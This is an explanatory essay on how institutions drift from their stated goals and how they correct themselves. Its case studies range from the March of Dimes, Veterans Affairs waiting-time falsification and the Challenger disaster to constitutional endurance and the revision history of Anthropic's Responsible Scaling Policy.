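# How institutions correct themselves when they drift from their goals, and how to measure it

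## What drift is, and what it takes to correct it

An institution is a lasting organisation, or set of rules, with a stated purpose and people who act in its name. Tax agencies, hospitals, charities, companies and AI laboratories all qualify. Most have a reference goal, a written or agreed statement of purpose that anyone can check their conduct against. Institutional drift occurs when what an institution does moves further from its reference goal without the approval of the people entitled to set that goal. A food charity that spends a little more each year on its offices and a little less on food is drifting, unless the people entitled to set its purpose have agreed to the change.

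That last condition matters most, because institutions change all the time, and many of them should as needs disappear and people learn things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that it might be good for an institution to stay stable except for changes that come from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They are writing about highly stable institutions that AI systems would run, but the idea also applies to human ones. So does their warning that some methods of suppressing drift would also suppress the changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would want to keep. Anyone who sets out to correct drift therefore needs a way to distinguish it from legitimate change, and cannot just punish every departure from the founding document.

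### A charity that achieved its aim

In January 1938 President Franklin D. Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now March of Dimes. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) gives its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against paralytic polio. Volunteers in 3,100 county chapters collected small donations, which paid for research and patients' care. When Jonas Salk, one of the foundation's grantees, began to develop a vaccine in 1951, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, saw that success could leave it without a mission. He compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete, and asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next.

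Glasser investigated his concerns systematically. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for the foundation, and a research bureau at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. Glasser wrote 28 criteria for judging proposals and found 16 health problems that needed urgent attention. News that the vaccine worked came in April 1955. In November 1956 O'Connor, Glasser and two other senior men met in the Bahamas and chose arthritis and birth defects over geriatrics and mental health. O'Connor announced the new programme at a New York press conference, which the March of Dimes dates to 22 July 1958, and radio, television and newsreels covered it nationally.

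This was a change of goal, not drift. The foundation's leaders decided on it and announced it, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. Contributions fell for about ten years from a 1954 peak of more than $64 million, and rose again only in 1965, after the leaders had handed arthritis to another charity and narrowed the mission to birth defects. The fall wasn't entirely a reaction to the new mission, though. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, notes that donations had begun to drop before the results of the vaccine trial were out.

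Dron's history, which draws on the charity's archives, also makes the change look less high-minded. The leaders wanted a cause that would keep their volunteers and donors. Glasser wrote to O'Connor in 1954 that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", and that any new programme needed at least a slight promise that research would some day solve the problem. One journalist objected that the plan amounted to a large, broad fund in the hands of a single private charity. The change was probably partly self-preservation, guided by polling, but it still wasn't drift, because a legitimate change can be self-serving or unwise.

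It is harder to say who was entitled to approve the new mission. Four men chose it. Pollsters had asked the volunteers for their opinions, but Baghdady and Maddock describe no vote. They do describe one at the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, where national officials had agreed to join forces with O'Connor's charity but the chapters voted to stay separate. If the polio chapters had held the same power, the outcome in 1958 might have been different. Unless an institution settles beforehand who may change its goal, people can argue indefinitely about whether a change was drift.

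The written goal can also lag behind what leaders have openly chosen to do. March of Dimes launched a national campaign against premature birth in 2003 but didn't add prematurity to its mission statement until 2005. An auditor relying only on the mission statement in 2004 might have reported a gap, but would have been wrong to call it drift. The purpose has since widened further, and March of Dimes' *History* now describes it as improving maternal and infant health.

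### Three signs of drift

When an institution changes its behavior, its values may have moved, or it may only be responding sensibly to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs for distinguishing the two, which they wrote for AI systems that keep learning about the world. All three also make sense for human institutions, but each can mislead.

The plainest kind of drift is contradiction, where an institution's conduct goes against a value that its founders stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see the clash. If O'Connor had announced nothing in 1958 and kept collecting dimes for polio while spending them on arthritis, anyone with the accounts and the mission statement could have seen the contradiction. But few goals are that clear, and leaders can word a goal so that hardly any conduct would contradict it. O'Connor presented the foundation of 1958 as a "flexible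 force" tied to no particular disease, and prepared for reporters to ask whether this was "a blank check to do whatever you choose". Single terms can be broad too. The foundation popularised the term "birth defects" and at first counted more than 600 of them, while a federal programme for disabled children tracked the incidence of six congenital malformations. Dron thinks the term was useful partly because it was so broad. A charity for birth defects in this sense could change its work a great deal without contradicting its stated goal.

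A rejected summary is a subtler sign of drift. People who held the original goal hear a short, faithful account of what the institution now does, and are confident that it has broken a rule they never wanted broken. This can catch cases that contradiction misses, since founders know what they meant as well as what they wrote. But Finnveden and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is easy to make a good decision sound terrible unless the summary includes every crucial piece of information. For example, in 1960 O'Connor stopped paying polio patients' hospital bills, having promised to go on paying them. A donor from 1938 would be appalled to hear only that. But chapters in half of the states were insolvent, they owed hospitals about $7 million, and donations had collapsed as polio receded. With those facts included, the decision looks more like triage.

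Finnveden and colleagues would handle this by defining "faithful" strictly, or by setting a very high bar for the listeners to conclude that something has gone wrong. The high bar would let more real drift go undetected. An institution run by AI systems could also consult an unaltered copy of an early system. Human institutions lack this option because their founders die or change their minds, and the papers they leave behind seldom cover the case at hand. Somebody has to guess how the founders would have reacted, and that person often works for the institution.

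Decisions can also depend on facts that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order in which the decision-makers heard the arguments. If a board would have voted the other way had the finance director spoken last, its goal did not determine the vote. For AI systems, Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing many copies of the original system, each with the evidence in a different order, and comparing their answers. An institution cannot repeat a board's first hearing of a case, but it could brief two separate panels in different orders.

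A group's decisions can depend on order even when nobody's values have changed. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's choice of which aircraft to own, made by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers belonged to the club and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that it appears possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they could not yet say how wide that range is. Order dependence therefore shows that the procedure determined the outcome, which is worth knowing but is a different fault from drift. Testing for order dependence also misses any drift that rests on a shared interest. If every member of a charity's board would lose a salary when the charity closed, the board may well vote to keep it open whoever speaks last.

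### The correction loop

Correcting an institution that has drifted from its goal takes four steps. First, a monitor (a person or body that looks for drift, such as an auditor or inspector) has to notice the drift. Second, the monitor's report has to reach an overseer (a person or body with the formal power to order a correction, such as a board, court or regulator). Third, the overseer has to decide to act. Fourth, the change has to last after people's attention has moved elsewhere. This sequence is the correction loop, and an institution's correction capacity is how reliably and quickly the loop brings it back to its goal.

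Since every step has to succeed, the chances multiply:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(acted on) × P(lasts)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 0.8 that someone notices the drift, 0.7 that the report gets through, 0.5 that someone acts and 0.8 that the change lasts. Their product is 0.224, so the institution corrects about 22% of its drift, even though no single step looks disastrous. The table shows the effect of improving different steps.

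| Change to the loop | Share of drift corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Noticing: from 0.8 to 1 | 28% |
| Reporting: from 0.7 to 1 | 32% |
| Acting: from 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% |
| All four steps at 0.9 | 66% |

Raising one step's success rate from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q*/*p*, so perfecting that step multiplies the total by 1/*p*. That factor is 1.25 for noticing and 2 for acting. An institution with these numbers could spend its whole budget on better audits, detect all of its drift, and still leave 72% of it uncorrected. In the last row, where every step works nine times in ten, about a third of the drift remains. To correct nine-tenths of it with four equally good steps, each would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

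The arithmetic assumes that improving one step leaves the other three unchanged, which may not be true. Extra inspectors can produce more reports than a board will read, which lowers the chance of action. Action can also encourage reporting, since staff who have seen a board act on one report have more reason to send another. An institution that fails to correct drift this year may also correct it next year, and two independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, would correct about 40% of drift. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a board that buried a report for fear of a scandal will have the same fear a year later.

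### Fixing the conduct or fixing the rule

Whether a correction lasts depends a good deal on what people corrected. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the Harvard organisational scholar Argyris (1982) uses a thermostat to distinguish two kinds of learning. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Argyris calls the equivalent in an organisation single-loop learning, in which people find and correct an error within the existing policy. Double-loop learning would be like a thermostat that could question whether 68 was the right setting.

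*Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) defines double-loop learning as a process in which people first examine and alter the governing variables, which are the values, beliefs and assumptions behind their actions, and only then alter the actions. The variables that count are the ones people act on, which may differ from the ones they profess, so an institution can drift while its mission statement remains sound. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses claims. A single-loop correction reverses the bad refusals, but they will soon return if managers rate staff by the number of claims they close each week and refusing a claim is quicker than checking it. A double-loop correction changes how managers rate staff.

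Argyris thinks that most of the methods organisations use to catch errors, including quality control and the audits of quality control, serve single-loop learning. He describes a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would calm things down. Argyris doubted it, but helped them get the technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones had moved inside the new system, where they were more difficult to see. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that it was now less likely that anyone could deal with it. The case shows how a single-loop repair can make a double-loop one harder, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and Argyris had predicted the outcome.

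Double-loop correction lets people question objectives as well as conduct, which creates a risk that someone with no right to change the reference goal will change it and call the result learning. O'Connor and his colleagues questioned an objective when they asked whether the polio foundation had to close, but this was not drift because the people entitled to decide did so openly. Staff can usefully question any rule, as long as the decision to change the goal stays with those entitled to make it.

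There is no established method for double-loop learning. Caceres Auqui and Furlan reviewed 128 studies of it from 1974 to 2021 and concluded that the idea, although widely cited, has had only a superficial effect on research and practice because it is hard to define and carry out. Argyris and his collaborator Donald Schön described their own partial successes in detail but left no step-by-step procedure. The distinction is still useful as a reminder to ask, after any correction, what produced the conduct and whether that cause remains.

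An institution is corrigible when the people in it neither resist nor evade those entitled to correct them. Institutional alignment is how well an institution's conduct serves the purposes and people it is meant to serve. Some argue that we should understand how to achieve it before anyone builds superintelligent AI. An institution can have either quality without the other. The polio foundation of 1950 was probably well aligned, given how much it did for research and patients. But Baghdady and Maddock call O'Connor an autocratic leader, and it is not obvious who could have stopped him if he had gone astray.

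## How institutions come to serve something other than their goal

The leaders of the polio foundation saw that their goal would soon be obsolete, chose another and told the public. Most institutions that end up serving something other than their goal never decide to. Their staff follow rules, meet targets and keep allies happy, and any of these sensible habits can pull an institution away from its purpose. These causes overlap in practice, but it helps to consider them separately because a monitor looking for one can easily miss another.

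### Rules and survival as ends in themselves

Goal displacement happens when people come to treat a means as the end. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) traces it to every large office's need for predictable behaviour, which leads the office to train its staff to be devoted to its rules. To be safe, the office instils more devotion than the work requires, much as engineers design a bridge to be stronger than it needs to be, in Merton's comparison. Staff then begin to treat the rules as absolute and forget what they were for. When an unforeseen case comes up, the office fails because its staff cannot adapt, even though the same discipline makes it efficient in general.

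Merton illustrates goal displacement with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years of continuous residence, and the naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American expedition, in a ship under the American flag, to a base on land that the United States had some claim to. The bureau said it had no authority to treat the base as American soil. The case is less damning than Merton suggests, because an office that settled territorial claims to help one sympathetic applicant would also be drifting from its goal, and the fault may have lain with the law. Rigid rule-following is goal displacement only when staff have the discretion to serve the rule's purpose and don't use it.

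Pensions and promotion by seniority keep the habit going by rewarding people who never break a rule, and colleagues who aren't competing with one another tend to close ranks. Merton repeats an account of officials who withheld information from an elected superior, or sent him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. Yet he thinks pride in the craft may explain more of their resistance than self-interest does. That pride also helps explain why insiders rarely see the problem. To them the rules stand for doing the job properly, and usually only someone who has stopped feeling that way notices the harm.

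Survival can displace a goal in much the same way. In *Political Parties*, first published in 1911, Michels (1966) asks why socialist parties committed to equality ended up under small, permanent leaderships. Ten thousand members cannot meet and debate, so they elect delegates, whom they at first control tightly. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. But as the work grows complicated, it needs people who know the law and can speak in public, and the posts become full-time and paid. Members then find their leaders hard to replace, because people acquire the skills for office by holding it. The German Social Democrats also ran a school for officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in the party or the unions as soon as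 the course ended, and only 40 went back to manual work.

Leaders also protected one another. In some German branches they took turns nominating each other as delegates to party congresses, and Michels reports that members often failed to notice. Members were grateful to their leaders and, because they voted, believed they were in charge. The leaders thought socialism was impossible without organisation, so to them protecting the party felt like pursuing socialism. This is good evidence of drift from a promise of democracy, but weaker evidence for Michels's further claim that such parties must become conservative, since leaders whom nobody can remove may still want what their members want.

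The sociologist Philip Selznick found that the need for allies changed policy more directly at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation founded in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. He called the mechanism cooptation. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition of it as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. The TVA faced powerful opposition from private electricity companies and needed local allies, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the lobby for better-off farmers. This won it local support, but its farm staff took on the colleges' outlook, sided against federal agencies that helped poorer farmers, and worked to undo a policy of keeping land around the reservoirs in public hands.

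The TVA's official philosophy was that a federal agency should work through local institutions, so people inside the agency saw its apparent surrender as a matter of principle. A chapter in *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) treats cooptation as a way for leaders to offer a share of power while trying to keep their own. At the TVA, the newcomers evidently got a real share. How far this case generalises depends on why it happened. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, gives more weight to New Deal conflicts and ruthless domination. On that reading, the outcome depended less on the needs of all organisations than on who won particular fights.

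### Motives that fade

Merton and Michels both start from structure (offices, rules and size). But two departments with the same rules can perform very differently. In *How institutions decay*, Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2024) look for the explanation in what motivates an organisation's members. They ask how it can lose its ability to reach its goals without an outside shock such as a budget cut.

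According to goal-framing theory, from social psychology, one of three outlooks, called frames, governs what a person notices and wants in any situation. In the hedonic frame people want to feel good now, which includes avoiding effort. In the gain frame they want money or status, and in the normative frame they want to do the right thing. The other two frames stay in the background until some cue brings one forward, and what colleagues do is a powerful cue. The normative frame is the weakest of the three, so it fades unless something keeps supporting it.

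Herzog and colleagues call an institution strong when its members are motivated enough that they would keep following its rules even if doing so became less convenient. When an institution decays, it loses this extra motivation first. Members keep complying until the extra motivation is gone, so a monitor who checks only their conduct will find nothing wrong before then.

The paper describes three types of decay. In one, members stop believing in the goal, or in their leaders' version of it. The paper's example is a marketing company whose chief executive promised openness, equality and a sense of family. Staff worked long hours without extra pay and forgave the occasional lapse. Then he decided to expand, and in three years the company grew from 12 employees to more than 30, and from 300 projects a year to 770. Employees saw this as greed. Over the next four years they blamed eight more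 incidents on hypocrisy, and they stopped asking him for his reasons. Growth isn't obviously a betrayal, so the company's conduct may have drifted less than its employees thought, but neither side could easily find out once employees had stopped asking.

In another type, people still believe in the goal but no longer have the will to pursue it, perhaps because they are exhausted or feel unfairly treated. Volunteers at a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence expected the work to make them feel good about themselves, but the centre expected them to cope alone with pain and self-doubt. Devoted volunteers left even though they were still committed to the cause.

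The remaining type begins when incentives strengthen the gain or hedonic frame until it crowds out the normative one. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, ever-rising performance standards pushed staff to book earnings before the company had made them. Because failure was not an option in Enron's culture, staff saw this as just registering early a deal that was bound to happen.

Once a few people's motives have shifted, others can follow through what Herzog calls a cultural slope. Colleagues watch one another but seldom discuss what they see, so each takes the others' conduct as evidence of what is normal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model shows how sensitive this process can be to small differences between people. Suppose each of 100 employees has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues they must see cutting a corner before they cut it too. If the thresholds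 run from 0 to 99, the person at 0 starts, the person at 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are doing it. If the person at 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, nobody follows the first person, even though a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two cases.

### Measures that replace the goal

Incentives usually need something to count, so institutions use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts what it was supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary policy a year earlier, writing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's version doesn't require dishonesty, because a proxy tracks a goal only under certain conditions,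 and people change those conditions when they start aiming at the proxy.

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs are a well-documented case. The department wanted new patients to get a primary care appointment within 14 days, and waiting times counted towards managers' appraisals, which could affect their pay. In May 2014 its inspector general reported on a sample of 226 veterans in Phoenix, Arizona.

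| New primary care patients in Phoenix | According to the hospital's data | According to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

The inspectors also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list. One method of understating waits relied on the software measuring them from the date a patient wanted to be seen. A scheduler could find the next free slot, however distant, offer it to the patient, and enter that date as the one the patient wanted, which made the recorded wait zero.

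A hospital can shorten waits by hiring doctors, which is slow and expensive, or make them look shorter by entering false dates. If whoever assigns the rewards can't tell the difference, falsification will tend to spread, and managers who refuse to do it will look worse than those who do. Senior officials may not notice, because they rely on the same figures that staff are falsifying. In Phoenix, the inspectors had to check patients' records to find the true dates.

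This drift is not inevitable. Herzog and colleagues point out that some contributions can be measured so precisely that there is little room for distortion, and that strong professional norms can counteract a bad indicator.

### When policy and practice separate

Phoenix had a policy on waiting times but ignored it in practice. Organisational researchers call this gap between policy and practice decoupling, an idea that John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. It often starts when outsiders, such as funders or regulators, expect an organisation to have a policy that gets in the way of its work. The organisation adopts the policy on paper, which earns it legitimacy, and carries on as before. The arrangement lasts because it lets outsiders record that the policy is in place and leaves managers free to run the work as they choose.

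Powerful leaders may also use decoupling to protect themselves. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares were less likely to do so where top executives had more power over the board. Gaps between policy and practice can persist because outsiders see the policy while staff see the practice, and few people have reason to compare them.

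A gap between means and ends is harder to detect. Staff carry out a policy faithfully, but the policy does nothing for the goal, so an inspector who checks compliance will always pass it.

Decoupling isn't always drift, because staff who quietly ignore a foolish rule imposed by an outside body may serve the institution's goal better than those who obey it. The pretence can still do damage over time. Herzog and colleagues cite research on companies whose social responsibility efforts were inconsistent, for instance generous towards outside causes but not towards their own employees. Staff who saw their employer as hypocritical were more emotionally exhausted, and more of them left.

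### How the abnormal became normal: Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how they and their managers came to accept the damage, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

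The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose a good deal more and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. This was the decisive step, because they then compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original expectation of none. In January 1985, after a cold launch, gas got past a primary ring, and the engineers reasoned that there was a second ring behind it. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in another joint and damaged the second ring too. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for flight after flight.

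If reviewers at each review accept damage up to 20% worse than was accepted at the previous one, the accepted damage after ten reviews can reach 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the original. Nobody would have approved a sixfold increase, because each reviewer could honestly report only a modest change.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them to justify the figure. The engineers had only patchy data linking cold to damage, and their own earlier reports had called the damage acceptable. Thiokol's managers overruled them. Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Schedule pressure mattered mostly because it had shaped what everyone regarded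 as normal long before that evening.

Each safe landing seemed to confirm the last decision. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode. Erosion was therefore a sign that something was wrong, and the remaining thickness was no measure of safety. His objection suggests that other institutions could compare each new anomaly with the original specification as well as with the previous anomaly.

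### Capture

In regulatory capture, an institution comes to serve the people it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so companies hire lawyers to pursue it and customers have little reason to oppose it. His theory fits the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business from 1938 and let in no new major airline for four decades.

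An industry seldom needs bribery to win over its regulators. They need the industry's data, learn the business from its experts, and may hope to work there later. If nearly every well-informed person they meet is from the industry, they can start to mistake its interests for technical facts. The Tennessee Valley Authority's farm staff had much the same experience with the agricultural colleges.

Yet in 1978 Congress opened the airline business to competition, with the support of the board's own chairman and over the objections of most of the large carriers. The board closed in 1985. Stigler's theory explains the forty years of regulation better than it explains how they ended.

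Capture can also happen inside an institution, when an overseer grows too close to the person it oversees. The director of Rochdale, a Dutch housing corporation, held his post for 19 years and had the corporation pay for a Maserati worth €160,000. Herzog and colleagues describe a board that trusted him too much to control him. A whistleblower had raised the alarm long before the press took an interest, so the first two steps of the correction loop, noticing and reporting, had worked. But the outside regulator did not intervene, and for years nobody acted. The director eventually received a three-year prison sentence.

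### Competition that punishes the faithful

An institution with sound rules and committed staff can still drift from its goal when it loses customers to rivals that care less about that goal. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. A garage that correctly fails a car risks losing the customer to another garage next time. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

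A garage owner in this position can still believe in clean air. Each owner can correctly say that a strict garage would lose business and the dirty cars would pass inspection elsewhere. That makes the drift hard to resist from inside, and it may not even feel like a choice. AI companies that promise to hold back unsafe systems, including Anthropic with its safety policy, face similar pressure.

Competition can also correct drift. Merton observed that a private company's client can protest by taking their business elsewhere, while the client of a public office usually cannot. Competition corrects drift that customers dislike, such as rudeness, but rewards drift that they want, such as a lenient test that harms someone else.

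How an institution promotes people affects how much of this pressure reaches them. In a study that Herzog and colleagues describe, Dutch auditors decided whether to accept hypothetical clients. Auditors whose firms based promotion on the revenue they brought in were significantly more likely to accept risky clients, in breach of professional standards, than those whose firms promoted by seniority. But Merton blamed promotion by seniority for timid rule-worship, so an institution that abolishes it to reduce one kind of drift may encourage another.

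### Whether the theories predict anything

Michels made the boldest prediction, since he called oligarchy a law. A single lasting democracy in a large organisation would refute it, and Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman found one in the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union. The union had two parties of its own that fought real elections, and leaders who lost left office. For *Union Democracy* (1956), the three and their colleagues interviewed more than 400 members. AcaWiki's summary describes the book as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

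The three researchers still accepted that most unions tend towards oligarchy, and asked what made the printers different. Part of their answer was that printers spent much of their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not control, which gave an opposition somewhere to form. Leaders also earned about as much as members, and could return to the print shop without losing much. This turns Michels's law into a testable, conditional claim that oligarchy is to be expected where losing office would ruin a leader and members can organise only through the leadership. One union is not enough to establish that claim, but the claim is more useful than a law with no exceptions. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) also describes oligarchy as a tendency rather than a law, at least in large parties.

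Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin later linked democracy in American unions to the radical, particularly communist, leaders of a certain period. In 2000, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied how some union branches had escaped the bureaucratic conservatism that Michels expected. The branches that changed most had been through a political crisis that brought in new leaders, had people with experience in other movements, and had support from their national union. So oligarchy is sometimes reversible, and the push to reverse it can come from a higher level of the organization.

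The theory of decay from within has had weaker tests. Herzog and colleagues offer their cases, nearly all of them failures, as illustrations. They draw on a Dutch report that reconstructed how 38 public and semi-public organisations decayed. In almost all of them, internal checks were missing, weak or sidelined, and more so the longer the top director had served. But without a comparison group of healthy organisations, we can't tell how many organisations with weak checks and long-serving directors came to no harm. Experiments with hypothetical decisions provide better evidence about causes. Senior Indonesian civil servants, for example, were much less inclined to take a bribe when they learned that colleagues or superiors had refused one. That supports the claim that people take cues from each other, but not the larger claim that institutions decay unless someone keeps intervening.

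The loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, was something like a real test of her account. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and it broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it, and as the shuttles kept landing safely NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators drew the parallel with Challenger, but Vaughan worked on their report, so they were not an independent check on her theory. Even so, the pattern had recurred at the agency she had studied while her explanation was in print.

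## Writing down the goal, and deciding who may change it

Feynman could call the O-ring erosion a failure because the shuttle's design allowed for none. If NASA had rewritten the specification in 1981 to permit a little erosion, his objection would have been much weaker, though the rings would have been no safer. To catch its own drift, an institution needs a written goal and a rule about who may change it, and both are hard to get right.

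A vague goal, such as improving maternal and infant health, is hard to check, while a precise one is easier to check but goes out of date, as the goal of fighting polio did. Institutions often deal with this by layering, with a broad purpose at the top that seldom changes and precise rules below it that are easier to revise. Countries do the same with constitutions, statutes and regulations. Layering works as long as somebody watches the lower layers, because a series of small revisions there can make the purpose meaningless without changing its wording.

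It also matters who makes the revisions. Suppose that keeping a rule places a burden *c* on an institution this year, and that changing it places a burden *r*, which includes the votes its leaders must win and the embarrassment of backing down. A purely self-interested institution keeps the rule only while *c* is smaller than *r*. If the managers whom the rule restrains can rewrite it at their next meeting, *r* is close to zero, and the rule restrains them only when obeying it is almost no burden. It is easy to raise *r* by making every change difficult, but harder to make only the self-serving changes difficult.

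### Charters, entrenchment, outside approval and change logs

A charter puts the purpose in a founding document that courts or regulators can enforce, so its strength depends on the law. Delaware lets companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. State law used to require two-thirds of shareholders' votes to give up that status. In 2020 the legislature cut this to a simple majority, and companies that had relied on the statute lost the two-thirds protection even though their charters had not changed.

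Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, usually by requiring a larger majority or a second vote after a delay. Germany's constitution forbids outright any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the country's division into states. The requirement for a larger majority must itself be entrenched, because otherwise a simple majority could repeal it and then change the rule it protected. The main drawback of entrenchment is that it also obstructs good changes.

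Outside approval can be more selective. In England and Wales, a charitable company needs the consent of the regulator, the Charity Commission, before it alters its purposes, and the commission's staff don't lose their jobs if the charity closes. Under such a rule, O'Connor and his three colleagues would have had to persuade someone with no stake in keeping the polio foundation's volunteers together. But the approving body has to be independent in practice. It too is at risk of capture if the institution chooses its members or supplies all its information.

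The easiest device to set up is a public change log, in which an institution publishes each revision with its reasons. A log can't block a change and deters one only through embarrassment, so it depends on outsiders who read it and can respond by withdrawing money, labour or trust. Embarrassment should deter bad changes more than sensible ones, which leaders can explain easily, but a competent writer can find a respectable reason for nearly any change.

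### How long constitutions last

The largest body of evidence about which written commitments last comes from national constitutions. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 constitutional systems since 1789. They counted a constitution as dead when it was replaced or suspended, and used survival analysis, a statistical method common in medical research, to estimate what raised or lowered the risk of death in a given year. The method can include constitutions still in force, whose final age is unknown. It also helped them separate the effects of a constitution's design from those of political crises.

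By one estimate, a national constitution has an expected lifespan of about 19 years. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, which he had calculated from mortality tables as the length of a generation.

Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, probably because people who can repair a document have less reason to throw it away. Constitutions also tended to last longer when more of the public and the main political groups took part in writing or approving them, because more people would then defend them later. Detailed constitutions lasted longer too, even though lawyers often praise short ones that leave room for interpretation. The three researchers suggest that negotiating the details makes the parties reveal what they want and invest in the result.

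These are correlations, and a country whose factions can cooperate on an inclusive, detailed constitution may be one where constitutions would last anyway. Ginsburg and Melton also argued in a 2015 article that a country's "amendment culture", meaning how readily it has amended its constitutions before, predicts amendment better than the formal difficulty of the procedure does. An entrenched clause may therefore give less protection than its drafters hope, and an unprotected one may survive for decades because politicians think it improper to change it.

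A constitution can also last a long time without being obeyed. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and Stalin's Great Terror reached its height over the next two years. The constitution lasted until 1977, more than twice the expected span. Rulers have little reason to replace a text that doesn't constrain them. Easy amendment can keep a document in force while its substance disappears, and counting the years it lasted doesn't show whether this happened.

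### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is voluntary and detailed, and the company can amend it easily. Under the current version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish every new version and log what changed.

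The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model acquired a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

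The word "implicitly" left room for argument, and so did an escape clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic extended the clause from emergencies to competition. The clause then applied if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic dropped the pledge itself 16 months later.

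Also in October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had fallen short of its own rules in four ways. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and its evaluations in one domain could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and the new version of the policy lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months.

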